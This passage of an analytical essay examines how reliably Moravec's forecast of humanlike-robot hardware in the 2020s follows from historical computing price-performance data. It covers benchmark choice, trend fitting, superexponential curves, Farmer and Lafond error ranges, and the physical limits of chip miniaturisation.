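A constant error of a factor of two would matter little, because it would shift the forecast by only one doubling time. But tests that give similar speeds for a machine can still give different rates of improvement. Nordhaus compared his own index with WorldBench, a test that runs ordinary office and home programs. From 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar grew by 86 percent a year on his index and by 68 percent on WorldBench. These rates imply doubling times of about 13 and 16 months, a difference that adds up to about four years over 20 doublings. The two samples contained different machines, which may explain part of the gap.

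### Rating machines that cannot run the tests

Nobody can run SPEC-95 on a mechanical calculator. In *Mind Children*, Moravec had rated machines by how much information they process per second. Nordhaus gives the formula in this form:

power ∝ (6 + log₂ memory + ½ × word length) ÷ average time per operation

The word length is the number of bits the machine handles at once. The numerator estimates how much information one operation involves, and the average time is based on seven additions for every multiplication. Historians can find or estimate these quantities for nearly every computer since 1940 and for many earlier calculators. The drawback is that addition and multiplication are only a small part of what later computers do.

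Knight's ratings for the 1950s and 1960s also came from a formula, which weighted about 30 characteristics of each machine according to studies of how real scientific and commercial programs ran. Later compilers of such ratings did much the same. The Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers from the 1950s 60s 70s* (2023) describes another model of this sort, built from data on 209 systems of the early 1980s. Many of the points on the older half of any such curve are therefore estimates from machines' specifications rather than timings on a common task.

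Nordhaus had to chain several measures into one index, using addition times for the oldest devices, Knight's ratings for the middle period, and benchmarks after that. To check whether the scale had drifted, he had a 1.7 GHz Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. According to Moravec's formula, the computer was 4.7 × 10^11 times as fast as a person calculating by hand, and according to the chained index it was 4.1 × 10^11 times as fast. The two figures are very close for a scale that spans more than eleven orders of magnitude, but the test covers only simple arithmetic.

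### Converting instructions to floating-point operations

MIPS is suitable for comparing computers over a long period because researchers can estimate it for almost any machine. Few FLOP/s figures exist for early computers, although that measure suits scientific programs and modern AI programs.

Two figures from Nordhaus give a conversion between MIPS and FLOP/s. On his scale, where calculation by hand equals one, a 1-MIPS machine scores about 150 million, and each floating-point operation per second equals roughly 475. Dividing the first figure by the second makes 1 MIPS about 320,000 FLOP/s. This puts Moravec's target at 3.2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, almost the same as under the conversion Grace used.

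The conversion factor doesn't stay fixed, however. Sandberg and Bostrom's study of brain emulation found that FLOP/s rose only as the 0.89th power of MIPS, according to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015). If so, when MIPS increases a millionfold, FLOP/s increases only about 220,000-fold. A conversion factor that is right for a VAX would then be off by a factor of four or five for a machine with a million times the MIPS.

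The two units also give different trends. Sandberg and Bostrom found that MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, and FLOP/s per dollar every 7.7 years. A millionfold increase, about the gap Moravec had to close, would take 34 years at the first rate and 46 at the second. Their LINPACK test for FLOP/s, which solves large sets of linear equations, resembles scientific work more than typical desktop programs, so neither rate is simply correct.

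### Which series confirm Moravec's

Several later curves look much like Moravec's, but some of them reuse his numbers. The engineers Koh and Magee took most of their data from him, and Muehlhauser and Rieber extended that series to 2014. *Exponential Growth of Computing*, the list of sources for a widely reproduced chart by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, includes Moravec's data file. If Moravec recorded the wrong speed or price for an early machine, the error may well appear in all of these curves, so their agreement with his does little to confirm his figures.

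Nordhaus's study is a partial check on Moravec's data. Moravec's work inspired it, and AI Impacts counts it among the studies that draw on his data. But Nordhaus found that data poorly documented and sometimes inaccurate, and set out to verify all of it from original sources, including US Army surveys of early computers. For machines built before the Second World War, he still found estimates that differed by as much as a factor of three. In the 2007 version, he considered only 12 of the 32 pre-1940 technologies to have reasonably reliable figures for both price and performance.

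Sandberg and Bostrom's series seems to be the most independent of Moravec. They used John McCallum's *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003*, a table that lists instruction rates, LINPACK results and several generations of SPEC scores by machine. The table doesn't appear to draw directly on Moravec's list. Nordhaus also relied on McCallum for machines up to 2003, so his study and Sandberg and Bostrom's are not fully independent of each other.

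For each series, the table gives the time performance per dollar took to grow tenfold, converted from annual rates or doubling times where necessary.

| Series | Overlap with Moravec's data | Long-run pace | Fastest recent pace reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | His own list | 6.6 years, 1950s to 1970s | 3.3 years, late 1990s |
| Nordhaus, 2001 | Partial | 5.3 years, 1940–2001 | 3.9 years, since 1980 |
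| Nordhaus, 2007 | Partial | 5.1 years, 1945–2006 | 3.1 years, 1985–1995 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, MIPS | None apparent | 5.6 years, 1940s to early 2000s | 3.5 years, at the end of the series |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, FLOP/s | None apparent | 7.7 years, same period | Not estimated |
| Koh and Magee, extended by Muehlhauser and Rieber | Large | 5.2 years, 1940–2014 | Not given before 2000 |

The checks support Moravec's claim that progress was unusually fast in the 1990s, but give less support to his view that it kept accelerating throughout. Nordhaus found that the cost of computing took about three years to halve from 1975 to 1985, the slowest decade since the war, and he could not explain the slowdown. Sandberg and Bostrom also found a slowdown in the 1970s and 1980s, whereas Moravec's figures show steady progress in the 1970s and faster progress in the 1980s. If the later studies are right,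 the fast growth of the 1990s was partly a recovery from a slow period, which makes it a weaker basis for predicting further acceleration.

### Specialised chips

These series mainly follow general-purpose processors. Clemmensen, the systems architect who proposed building a cheap Deep Blue from reprogrammable chips, questioned this focus in 1998. He agreed that specialised hardware had usually been more trouble than it was worth, because general-purpose computers caught up before programmers had the tools to use it. But he described a cycle in which ordinary processors take over a task, such as running a telephone modem, and hardware designers move on to harder ones, such as faster modems.

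Moravec cited graphics hardware as a strong example of useful specialised chips, but still doubted that such chips would keep their advantage. He had seen robotics researchers spend about five years getting special vision computers to work, by which time an ordinary machine offered the same power more cheaply. Over five years, ordinary computers improved tenfold if their performance doubled every 18 months, and about thirtyfold if it doubled every year. A special chip needed at least that much of an advantage to be worth the wait. When ordinary processors improve more slowly, as they did after the early 2000s, a smaller advantage is enough. Graphics chips later became the standard hardware for AI, so Clemmensen was right to doubt a forecast based only on general-purpose computers.

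Special-purpose chips are hard to place on the curve, as Moravec's treatment of Deep Blue illustrates. The machine examined 200 million chess positions a second. A program on an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so it would have taken about 3 million MIPS to match that speed. Deep Blue's general-purpose processors ran at only about 1,000 MIPS. The same computer could therefore appear at two points on the chart, more than eleven doublings apart, depending on whether it is rated for chess or for general computing.

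### Precision and memory bandwidth

Makers of graphics and AI chips usually quote peak performance, the speed a chip would reach if every arithmetic unit were always busy. They quote it separately for each numerical precision. FP32 arithmetic uses 32 bits per number, FP16 uses 16, FP8 uses eight, and FP4 uses four, enough to represent at most 16 different values. Circuits for shorter numbers are smaller, so designers can fit more of them on a chip.

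If a chip's peak speed doubles each time the length of the numbers halves, its FP4 speed is eight times its FP32 speed. A forecaster who plots FP32 speed for one year's chip and FP4 speed for a later one adds three doublings to the trend, even if the two chips are identical. At Moravec's rates, that is three to four and a half years of apparent progress. To plot both figures on one trend line, the forecaster therefore needs a rule for how much a lower-precision operation counts relative to a higher-precision one.

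One option is to compare computers only on numbers of the same length, as Nordhaus did with the addition times of early calculators. Using only FP32 figures keeps the series comparable, but it misses a real gain if a robot's programs work just as well with shorter numbers.

The alternative is to keep the task fixed, as Moravec did for Deep Blue. One could time a modern chip on the edge and motion detection that he used for the retina and count each detection as 100 instructions. This fits his target better, because he derived the target from a task, and it lets the programmer use whatever precision works. But it requires a new measurement for every chip, and a chip that detects edges well may be much worse at planning a movement.

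Even at a fixed precision, a chip may fall far short of its peak because its memory bandwidth, the amount of data its memory can deliver each second, is too low. For example, a chip might be able to do 10^14 FP32 operations per second but have a memory that delivers only 10^12 bytes per second. Each FP32 number takes four bytes, so the memory supplies 2.5 × 10^11 numbers per second. If every operation needs a new number from memory, the chip runs at one four-hundredth of its peak. It can run much faster on programs that use each number many times, such as those that process many images together. A robot reacting to a single stream of images has fewer opportunities to reuse numbers.

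General-purpose computers have the same problem. Benchmarks that exercise memory, like the ones Moravec used, reflect it, but peak figures don't. The imaginary chip's peak speed would meet Moravec's target, but the chip would take 100 seconds to read once through the 100 million megabytes in his memory target, rather than the one second he thought suitable.

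## Fitting the trend and computing the date

Once a forecaster has a target, a starting machine and a doubling time, a single formula gives the crossing date:

crossing date = start year + doubling time × log₂(target ÷ starting price-performance)

The logarithm to base 2 counts the doublings between the starting machine and the target. Moravec's table ends in 1997 with the Gateway G6-200, which gave 119 MIPS per $1,000. His target of 100 million MIPS for $1,000 is about 840,000 times as much, and log₂ 840,000 is 19.7. The date then depends on how long each doubling takes:

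| Doubling time | Years needed | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 19.7 | About 2017 |
| 18 months | 29.5 | 2026 or 2027 |
| 24 months | 39.4 | 2036 |

Moravec reported all three of these doubling times, for the late 1990s, the 1980s and the earlier post-war decades respectively. Only the 1980s rate leads to the 2020s. To reach the target in that decade, price-performance must double every 14 to 20 months, slower than the 12 months he gave for the late 1990s.

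An error in the doubling time shifts the predicted date much more than an error in the starting speed or the target. Adding one month to the doubling time delays the date by about 20 months, because it lengthens each of the 19.7 doublings.

### How the endpoints set the rate

The simplest way to estimate the doubling time is to take two machines and divide the years between them by the number of doublings. ENIAC, an electronic computer from 1946, delivered 6.7 × 10^-7 MIPS per $1,000. This figure doubled 27.4 times in the 51 years between ENIAC and the Gateway, or once every 1.9 years on average. At that pace, the remaining 19.7 doublings would take until about 2034.

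Other starting points in Moravec's data give other dates. Each row below ends with the Gateway in 1997:

| Starting point | MIPS per $1,000 | Doubling time (years) | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation by hand, 1892 | 8.4 × 10^-11 | 2.6 | 2048 |
| Zuse-4, 1945 | 5.0 × 10^-9 | 1.5 | 2027 |
| ENIAC, 1946 | 6.7 × 10^-7 | 1.9 | 2034 |
| Best machines of 1990 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 2024 |
| Moravec's remark about 1990 | 1 | 1.0 | 2017 |
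| Best machine of 1994 | 31.6 | 1.6 | 2028 |
| Median machine of 1994 | 15.6 | 1.0 | 2017 |

The Zuse-4 and ENIAC were built only a year apart, but starting the trend from one instead of the other changes the predicted date by seven years. The Zuse-4 calculated with electromechanical relays and ENIAC with vacuum tubes, which made ENIAC about 130 times better value. A forecaster who starts with the Zuse-4 counts that jump as part of the trend, and so assumes similar jumps will continue.

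The two rows for 1990 also give dates seven years apart. Moravec wrote that 1 MIPS cost $1,000 in a cheap personal computer that year, but his own table lists two machines at 3.5 MIPS per $1,000, and the median for the year is about 3. Starting from the lower figure makes progress up to 1997 look faster. It adds less than two doublings, but over only seven years that cuts the doubling time from about 16 months to 12.

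The rows for 1994 raise a doubt about the 12-month doubling time. If the Gateway was a typical machine for 1997, it makes sense to compare it with the median machine of 1994, which gives a price-performance doubling time of 12 months. But if it was one of the best of its year, the right comparison is with the best machine of 1994, and the doubling time was 19 months. We can't tell from the table which comparison is right, because it lists only one machine for 1997.

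A forecaster can rely less on single machines by fitting a least-squares line, which minimises the total squared distance between the line and the points, but must still choose which period to fit. *What Next?*, a paper on goals for computing research, divides the history of performance per dollar into three periods. Performance per dollar doubled every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after 1985. Starting from the Gateway's 119 MIPS per $1,000, hardware for humanlike robots would arrive in 2135, 2042 or 2017 at these respective rates.

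The crossing date also depends on which study is used. In the more recent estimates that Nordhaus cites, quality-adjusted computer prices fall by 25 to 45 percent a year. A 25 percent decline gives a crossing date of about 2044, and a 45 percent decline gives about 2020.

Moravec's "2020s" is therefore a reasonable middle value, but his data are also consistent with other dates. Of the seven dates in the table, three fall in that decade, two are earlier and two are later. All seven fit the more cautious prediction in the caption to his chart, that the pace would make humanlike robots possible "before the middle of the next century".

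The choice of growth rate changes the predicted date less as hardware gets closer to the target. AI Impacts reports an extension of the MIPS series to 2014, when $1,000 bought roughly 630,000 MIPS, 7.3 doublings short of the target. At the 2000 to 2014 rate, a doubling about every 14 months, hardware would reach the target in about 2023. At the average rate since 1940, it would do so in 2025 or 2026. Starting from the Gateway in 1997, the same two rates give dates about seven years apart.

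### The same sum for memory

Moravec's target also includes 100 million megabytes of memory. The Gateway had 64 megabytes and cost $2,950, so $1,000 bought 21.7 megabytes. The target is 4.6 million times as much, which takes 22.1 doublings. Memory would reach the target in 2019, 2030 or 2041 if it doubled every 12, 18 or 24 months, respectively. If speed and memory improve at the same rate, memory reaches its target two to five years after speed does, because the Gateway had far less than the one megabyte per MIPS that Moravec recommended.

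The table is a poor guide to how fast memory was improving, since it records whatever memory each machine had. The median machine in 1990 had about 0.4 megabytes per $1,000, which implies that memory per dollar doubled every 15 months up to 1997 and gives a crossing date of 2024. The Step 486/33, from the same year, had 80 megabytes, or 6.5 megabytes per $1,000. Measured from that machine, memory per dollar doubled only every four years, and the crossing date is 2086.

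Later data suggest that memory is the harder part of the target to reach. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (Muehlhauser and Rieber, 2014) found that computations per dollar were still growing exponentially but that growth in memory per dollar had slowed, both for DRAM, which makes up most of a computer's main memory, and for the faster SRAM. According to a computing textbook quoted in the paper, the capacity of DRAM chips quadrupled every three years for two decades, then doubled every two years from 1998, and doubled only once between 2006 and 2010.

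If memory per dollar had grown only as fast as the capacity of these chips, it would have doubled fewer than six times between 1997 and 2010. More than 16 doublings would have remained, which would take until about 2043 at two years each. Capacity per chip is only a rough proxy for price, but a forecaster who looks at speed alone could easily predict a date that is a decade too early.

### Curves that bend upward

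So far each sum has used a constant doubling time. Moravec thought the doubling time was shrinking, and wrote that his graph hinted at "further contractions in time scale". He didn't fit a curve to this acceleration, but his figures are enough to show what one would do to the date. Suppose the doubling time was 24 months in 1980 and 12 months in 1997. Three simple assumptions about what comes next lead to very different results:

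- If the doubling time stays at 12 months, the target arrives in about 2017.
- If it keeps halving every 17 years, the target arrives in 2011.
- If it keeps falling by the same number of months each year, the target arrives in 2009, and the doubling time reaches zero in 2014.

The third curve matches the other two on the pace of improvement in 1997 and the years just before, yet it was wrong by a factor of 10,000 within 12 years, by Moravec's later estimate of home computers. Its predictions soon become absurd. It predicts 48 doublings of price-performance between 1997 and 2013, while a constant doubling time of 12 months gives 16, so the two forecasts for 2013 differ by a factor of four billion.

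Mathematicians call growth of the third kind hyperbolic. Slate Star Codex's *1960*, a blog post on the history of economic growth, explains it with an imaginary population of 100 million in the year 1 that takes 1,000 years to double, then 500, then 250, and so on. These intervals add up to only 2,000 years, so the population becomes infinite around the year 2000. The engineer Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to the actual world population in 1960, and titled their paper "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Population growth began to slow within about a decade.

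For the 1998 commentary, Sandberg tried to fit a hyperbolic curve to Moravec's data, without success. He reported that the growth seemed to be "just superexponential", meaning faster than exponential but without a date at which it becomes infinite.

A double exponential has this property. In such a curve, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, as in the second of the three assumptions above. Kurzweil fitted one to twentieth-century machines in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*:

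log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

Here S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. In this formula, the doubling time shrinks from about four years in 1900 to 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. S reaches Kurzweil's target of 10^16 calculations per second in 2023, and Moravec's target of 10^14 in late 2016 if one calculation counts as one instruction.

The shrinking doubling time only partly explains why these dates are so early. If it had stopped shrinking in 1997, the formula would reach Moravec's target in 2019 and Kurzweil's in 2027 or 2028, about three and four years later, respectively. The dates are also early because the formula starts high, giving about 460 million calculations per second for $1,000 in 1997, nearly four times the Gateway's figure.

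Kurzweil also gave a reason to expect the bend. He assumed that the power of computers is proportional to what people know about building them, and that more powerful computers help people learn faster. These two assumptions alone produce ordinary exponential growth. He then also assumed that spending on computing grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate itself rise. Stronger feedback would give a hyperbolic curve, but he rejected that because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. The argument depends on spending continuing to grow at the same rate.

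Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested these curves statistically in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They used six series from Koh and Magee, covering data storage, data transmission and computing speed, each with and without taking cost into account. Five begin in the nineteenth century. They kept only record-setting machines and allowed for the tendency of departures from a trend to persist for some years. They could reject a constant doubling time in all six series.

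They compared three kinds of bent curve: a hyperbolic curve, a double exponential, and a pair of straight lines (on the logarithmic scale) that meet at a break. After a penalty for each curve's number of adjustable parameters, the pair of lines scored better than the hyperbolic curve in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbolic curve in four. These differences were too small to show which curve was right. The curves nearly coincide within the data, but beyond it "the extrapolations diverge wildly". The dates at which the hyperbolic curves become infinite were also too uncertain to be useful.

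If the pair of straight lines describes the trend correctly, the pace picked up once, perhaps around the Second World War, and then stayed constant, so there is no reason to assume further acceleration when computing Moravec's date. Nagy and colleagues were wary of this curve too, because a forecaster who allows one break has no grounds for ruling out another. Their test also doesn't independently confirm Moravec's acceleration, because its computing data come largely from him.

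*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) takes the opposite view, that individual technologies improve at a constant yearly rate over the long run. The two views can be reconciled, because a curve that bends over more than a century can be almost straight for a few decades. A forecaster looking 30 years ahead may do well enough with a straight line through the last 50 years of data.

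The dispute has continued into the 2020s. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, an essay published online, extends Kurzweil's plot to 2023 and finds the trend "essentially unabated". It rejects recent estimates of a two- to three-year doubling time as guides to the future. But Kurzweil's formula rises by 21 orders of magnitude between 1900 and 2023, so a serious slowdown can be hard to see on the plot. If the doubling time had lengthened from 1.2 years to 2.5 for the last ten years, the machines would have fallen short of the formula by 1.3 orders of magnitude. That is only about 6 percent of the plot's height, but it is enough to delay a forecast by many years.

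### Time or production

All these curves treat time as the thing that drives progress. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed that costs depend on how much an industry has produced. According to Wright's law, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative production (the total number ever made) doubles:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

The constant a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how quickly producers learn. If production grows exponentially, cost falls exponentially over time, and Wright's law gives the same forecast as a constant doubling time, as the economist Devendra Sahal pointed out. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found that this is close to what happens in practice, so the two methods predicted past costs almost equally well.

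The laws give different forecasts if production stops growing at its old rate. Suppose, for simplicity, that the cost of computing halves whenever cumulative production doubles. Moravec's target then requires cumulative production to double 19.7 times. If each doubling takes 18 months, the date is 2026 or 2027, as before. If each takes three years because the market is becoming saturated, the date is 2056. A forecaster who extrapolates cost from time alone would miss this delay until prices reflected it.

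Under Wright's law, sales of the mass-market robots that Moravec hoped for would also bring the date forward, because the extra production would make computing cheaper. But a forecaster who uses the law has to predict production for 30 years, which may be no easier than predicting prices. Since the two laws performed about equally well on past data, the simpler time trend is a fair starting point, as long as demand keeps growing as it has.

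### A trend with accumulating shocks

A forecast date is hard to use without an error range. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) works out how wrong such forecasts tend to be, and compares two ways of describing a noisy trend. In both, y is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in a given year, and μ is the average yearly change in y.

Regression line: y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

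Random walk with drift: y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

In the regression, e(t) is a temporary departure from a fixed line, so after a bad year the forecaster expects the cost to return to the line. In the random walk, n(t) is a shock that permanently changes the level, so after a bad year the forecaster expects the cost to fall at the usual rate from its new, higher level.

Muehlhauser and Rieber give the example of hard drives, whose cost per gigabyte fell exponentially for about 30 years, until floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011 and prices rose. A regression line would have predicted a quick return to the old trend, while a random walk would have predicted that prices would resume their old rate of decline from the new, higher level. Prices stayed fairly flat for the next few years, which was worse than either forecast, though the random walk was closer.

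Because shocks accumulate in a random walk, the forecast gets less certain the further ahead it looks. If the shocks are independent of each other, the expected squared error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the volatility, the typical size of a yearly shock. The forecaster estimates the drift μ from m yearly changes in cost and forecasts τ years ahead. The first term, τ, comes from the shocks that will accumulate before the forecast date. The second, τ²/m, comes from the error in the estimated drift, whose effect on the forecast grows in proportion to τ. A longer history reduces the second term but not the first.

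Farmer and Lafond estimate the drift by subtracting the first value from the last and dividing by the number of years, so the values in between have no effect. The calculation from ENIAC to the Gateway uses the same method. If computing performance follows a random walk, the estimate should therefore be sensitive to its endpoints, and the term τ²/m measures that sensitivity.

### Testing the method on past technologies

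Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means making forecasts using only the data available at some past date and comparing them with what happened. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved. For each of the remaining 53, they estimated the drift and volatility from six years of data, forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead, then moved forward a year and repeated the process. This gave 6,391 forecasts.

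The errors grew with distance in about the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large. Farmer and Lafond explained the difference by autocorrelation, the tendency of a good year to follow a good year and a bad year a bad one. They added a quantity θ for its strength, which changes the expected squared error to

K² × [−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] ÷ (1 + θ²)

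With θ set at 0.63, this matched the size of the errors at nearly every forecasting distance. The match is partly by design, since 0.63 was chosen to fit the errors. Estimating θ directly from the technologies gave an average of only about 0.25. But a single value of θ fitted 20 distances at once, which was not guaranteed.

Two other findings bear on Moravec's forecast. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly too optimistic, though there were fewer of them to judge by. Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. On average, volatility was 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement. Computing improves faster than almost anything else in the sample, so forecasts of it should be among the least certain.

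### An error range for Moravec's date

The sample's three computing series have volatilities of 0.24 for the cost of transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM. A volatility of 0.24 means that a typical shock moves the cost about 27 percent above or below where the trend would have put it that year.

For a 30-year forecast made in 1997, the period since ENIAC can be treated as 51 yearly changes. Without autocorrelation, the bracket in the first formula is 30 + 900/51, or 47.6. Its square root is 6.9, and multiplying by 0.24 gives 1.66. This is a natural logarithm, so the typical error in price-performance is a factor of e^1.66, or about 5. With θ at 0.63, the error rises to a factor of almost 10, which at 18 months per doubling is a typical error of about five years in the date.

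The table repeats this calculation for all three volatilities. Its last column gives the dates when the edges of a two-standard-deviation band reach the target. If the model is right, the crossing date should fall between those dates about 95 percent of the time.

| Volatility from | Typical error after 25 years | Typical error after 30 years | Range around 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors (0.24) | Factor of 7, or 4.3 years | Factor of 10, or 4.9 years | 2019 to 2039 |
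| Hard disks (0.32) | Factor of 14, or 5.8 years | Factor of 20, or 6.5 years | 2017 to 2045 |
| DRAM (0.38) | Factor of 24, or 6.8 years | Factor of 36, or 7.8 years | 2015 to 2050 |

The ranges extend further on the late side because errors keep accumulating until the target is reached. The bottom row may be the most realistic. A technology whose cost halves every 18 months has a yearly improvement of 0.46 on Farmer and Lafond's scale, and their average relation between yearly improvement and volatility gives a volatility of 0.37.

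Even these ranges make the forecast look more reliable than it is, because they assume a doubling time of 18 months as if it had been estimated from 51 years of data, when the average over those years was 22 months. Farmer and Lafond found that errors fell as they used longer histories, up to the 16 yearly changes they could test properly. Using the average rate since ENIAC, as this finding suggests, gives a central date of 2034, with a range of 2023 to 2053 if we assume the volatility of transistors.

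The model can also estimate the chance that $1,000 will buy 100 million MIPS by 2030, Moravec's deadline. With a doubling time of 18 months and the volatility of transistors, the chance is about 75 percent. With the 22-month average, it is just under 30 percent. Using the volatility of DRAM instead of transistors lowers the 75 percent only to 66 percent, so the doubling time matters more than the volatility.

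Using only the recent past, when growth was fast, makes the range wider. With seven yearly changes, from 1990 to 1997, the typical error after 30 years is a factor of more than 50, or nearly nine years at 18 months per doubling. Correcting for such a short history would widen the range further.

All these figures apply the method beyond what was tested. The test covered forecasts up to 20 years ahead, and about three quarters of the 53 technologies were chemicals or metals. Component prices may also be more or less volatile than the price-performance of whole computers. The ranges leave out the large uncertainty in Moravec's target.

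### Lasting breaks in the trend

A random walk with drift assumes that a technology's cost can shift permanently but that its average rate of improvement stays the same. A flood or a price war can permanently raise or lower the cost, but progress then resumes at the same average rate. If that rate changes, the formula no longer describes the error.

If price-performance doubled every 18 months until 2007 and every 30 months after that, it would double 6.7 times in the first ten years, and the other 13 doublings would take until 2039 or 2040, at the edge of the range based on transistors. If it doubled every 36 months after 2007, the date would be 2046, well outside that range.

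The less history a forecaster used to update the estimate, the sooner they would notice the change. In 2017, the last five years alone would give the true doubling time of 30 months, the last 16 years would give 24 months, and the whole period since ENIAC would still give 22. A long history reduces error when the trend is stable, but it also hides a break when one happens. With a short history, a few bad years can look like a break.

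Farmer and Lafond knew that some of their technologies had gone through such breaks, but didn't model them. The breaks still contributed to the errors they measured, and probably account for part of the gap between a θ of 0.25 and one of 0.63. The error range therefore allows for breaks of average size and frequency, which is useful for forecasting many technologies at once. But Moravec was forecasting only one, over a period longer than any in the test, and a single large break could matter more than all the ordinary shocks together.

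Processor clock speed, for example, stopped growing exponentially in 2004. A chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book used a 2002 industry report to project clock speeds through 2016, but actual speeds fell far short. Computations per dollar kept growing because manufacturers began putting several processors on each chip. Past data alone would have given little reason to expect one trend to break and the other to continue.

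## Physical limits and earlier warnings of an end

A forecaster judging whether a trend will last has to look at the technology behind it as well as at past data. Moravec did so briefly in 1997, when he asked whether computing performance could keep growing at the same pace for another three decades. He based his answer mostly on what had happened the last time engineers said it could not.

### Two rounds of warnings

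In Moravec's account, miniaturisation drove the entire rise in computing performance. A smaller part has less inertia, switches faster on less energy, and leaves room for more parts. By the mid-1970s a chip held about ten thousand components, and its finest details were approaching 3 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Experienced engineers then wrote many articles warning that the end of this progress was near.

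The earlier warnings were based on specific problems, and the industry found specific remedies. Moravec listed the problems and remedies separately. The table pairs them by subject and shows which problems came up again in 1996.

| Obstacle in the mid-1970s | Remedy | Raised again in 1996? |
|---|---|---|
| Details nearly as small as the wavelength of the light that draws them | Light of shorter wavelength | Yes |
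| So few impurity atoms per component that components vary at random | A more precise way of implanting impurities | No |
| Strong electric fields that make atoms creep through the crystal | Lower voltages | No |
| Interference between neighbouring wires | Better insulators and shielding | Yes |
| More heat than anyone could remove | Lower voltages, better transistors and heat sinks | Yes |
| Too many external connections | Denser patterns of pins | No |
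| Memory cells that lose data to radiation | Packaging free of radioactive material | No |

In 1996, as circuit details approached 0.1 micrometres, scientific magazines and national newspapers carried articles suggesting that progress in electronics might end in a decade. Their new worries were that electrons would soon "tunnel" out of the smallest transistors, leaking through barriers too thin to hold them, and that a new factory would cost a billion dollars. Moravec took the factory's cost as a sign of fierce competition rather than of a limit.

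He thought the 1996 warnings repeated an old mistake. The remedies of the 1970s had existed in research laboratories for years, but engineers in the field were busy perfecting the established process and hardly noticed them. Once the need became acute, companies spent enormous sums to turn them into products. "Where there is sufficient financial incentive, there is a way," he wrote, and he believed the next remedies were already in laboratories.

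### What one recovery can show

The 1970s episode is good evidence that engineers can describe a technology's problems accurately and still misjudge its prospects. But it was a single case, since nobody in 1997 knew how the second round of warnings would turn out. Moravec was also bound to find a recovery when he looked back, because people rarely extrapolate a trend that has already ended.

Overcoming technical obstacles doesn't guarantee any particular pace of progress either. In a 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec again concluded that the millionfold gap between computers and the human brain could close in ten years. Chip makers did get past the obstacles of the time, but progress was much slower than that.

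The second round of warnings also involved details much closer to the size of atoms. Silicon atoms form a crystal whose repeating unit is about half a nanometre wide (a nanometre is a thousandth of a micrometre). A 3-micrometre detail spanned about 5,500 units, so engineers could halve it 12 times before reaching a single one. A 0.1-micrometre detail spanned about 180, which left seven halvings. Each halving in both directions makes room for four times as many components, so there was still plenty of space in 1997. But the failure of earlier warnings becomes weaker evidence against new ones each time the details shrink.

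### S-curves and Kurzweil's succession

A common objection to long extrapolations is that every technology follows an S-curve. It improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a ceiling. The simplest such curve is the logistic:

P(t) = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the date at which performance reaches half the ceiling. While P is small, the curve is almost exactly exponential, and it falls below a true exponential by the fraction P/L. A technology at a tenth of its ceiling has only 3.3 doublings left, but it is just 10 percent below the exponential. At half the ceiling, performance is still half of what the exponential would give.

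Computers of the same year differ by more than that in Moravec's table. In 1994, the best offered about four times as much computing power per dollar as the worst. His remark that "the graph shows no sign of abatement" is therefore weak evidence that growth would continue, because a technology with only a few doublings left would have produced much the same graph.

Kurzweil, who fitted a double exponential to a century of machines, accepted that each technology follows an S-curve but not that computing as a whole does. He argued that a new technology replaces each one that reaches its limit. He counted five so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to come next. A chain of S-curves can look like one long exponential if each successor has a higher ceiling and arrives in time. If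 a successor comes five years late and nothing improves in the meantime, the crossing date is delayed by five years.

All four of Kurzweil's handovers between technologies had happened by the 1960s, and there has been none since. Markov (2014) observed in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* that ordinary silicon chips were improving more slowly than before, but still faster than the most viable alternatives. A defender of Kurzweil could count each new transistor design as a new technology, but then almost any improvement would confirm the theory. Lloyd described Moore's law in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* as "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature", and the same is true of a rule that a successor technology always appears.

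### The successors Moravec named, and the ones that came

Moravec's main candidates were single-electron transistors and quantum dots, which switch by interference between electron waves. They suited miniaturisation because the interference pattern widens as the device shrinks, so heat disturbs it less. He wrote that the switching works at room temperature at about 10 nanometres. He expected chips made this way to be more than a thousand times as dense as those of 1997, and possibly a thousand times as fast. He thought such parts would probably begin to appear in ordinary chips towards 2007.

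According to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), manufacturers redesigned the transistor's gate, the electrode that switches it on and off, in 2007 and replaced the insulating layer beneath it with materials such as hafnium oxide. Markov noted that quantum dots can switch extremely fast, but that it is hard to send signals between distant ones. Moravec had hoped to avoid this problem because he thought chains of switches could replace much of the wiring.

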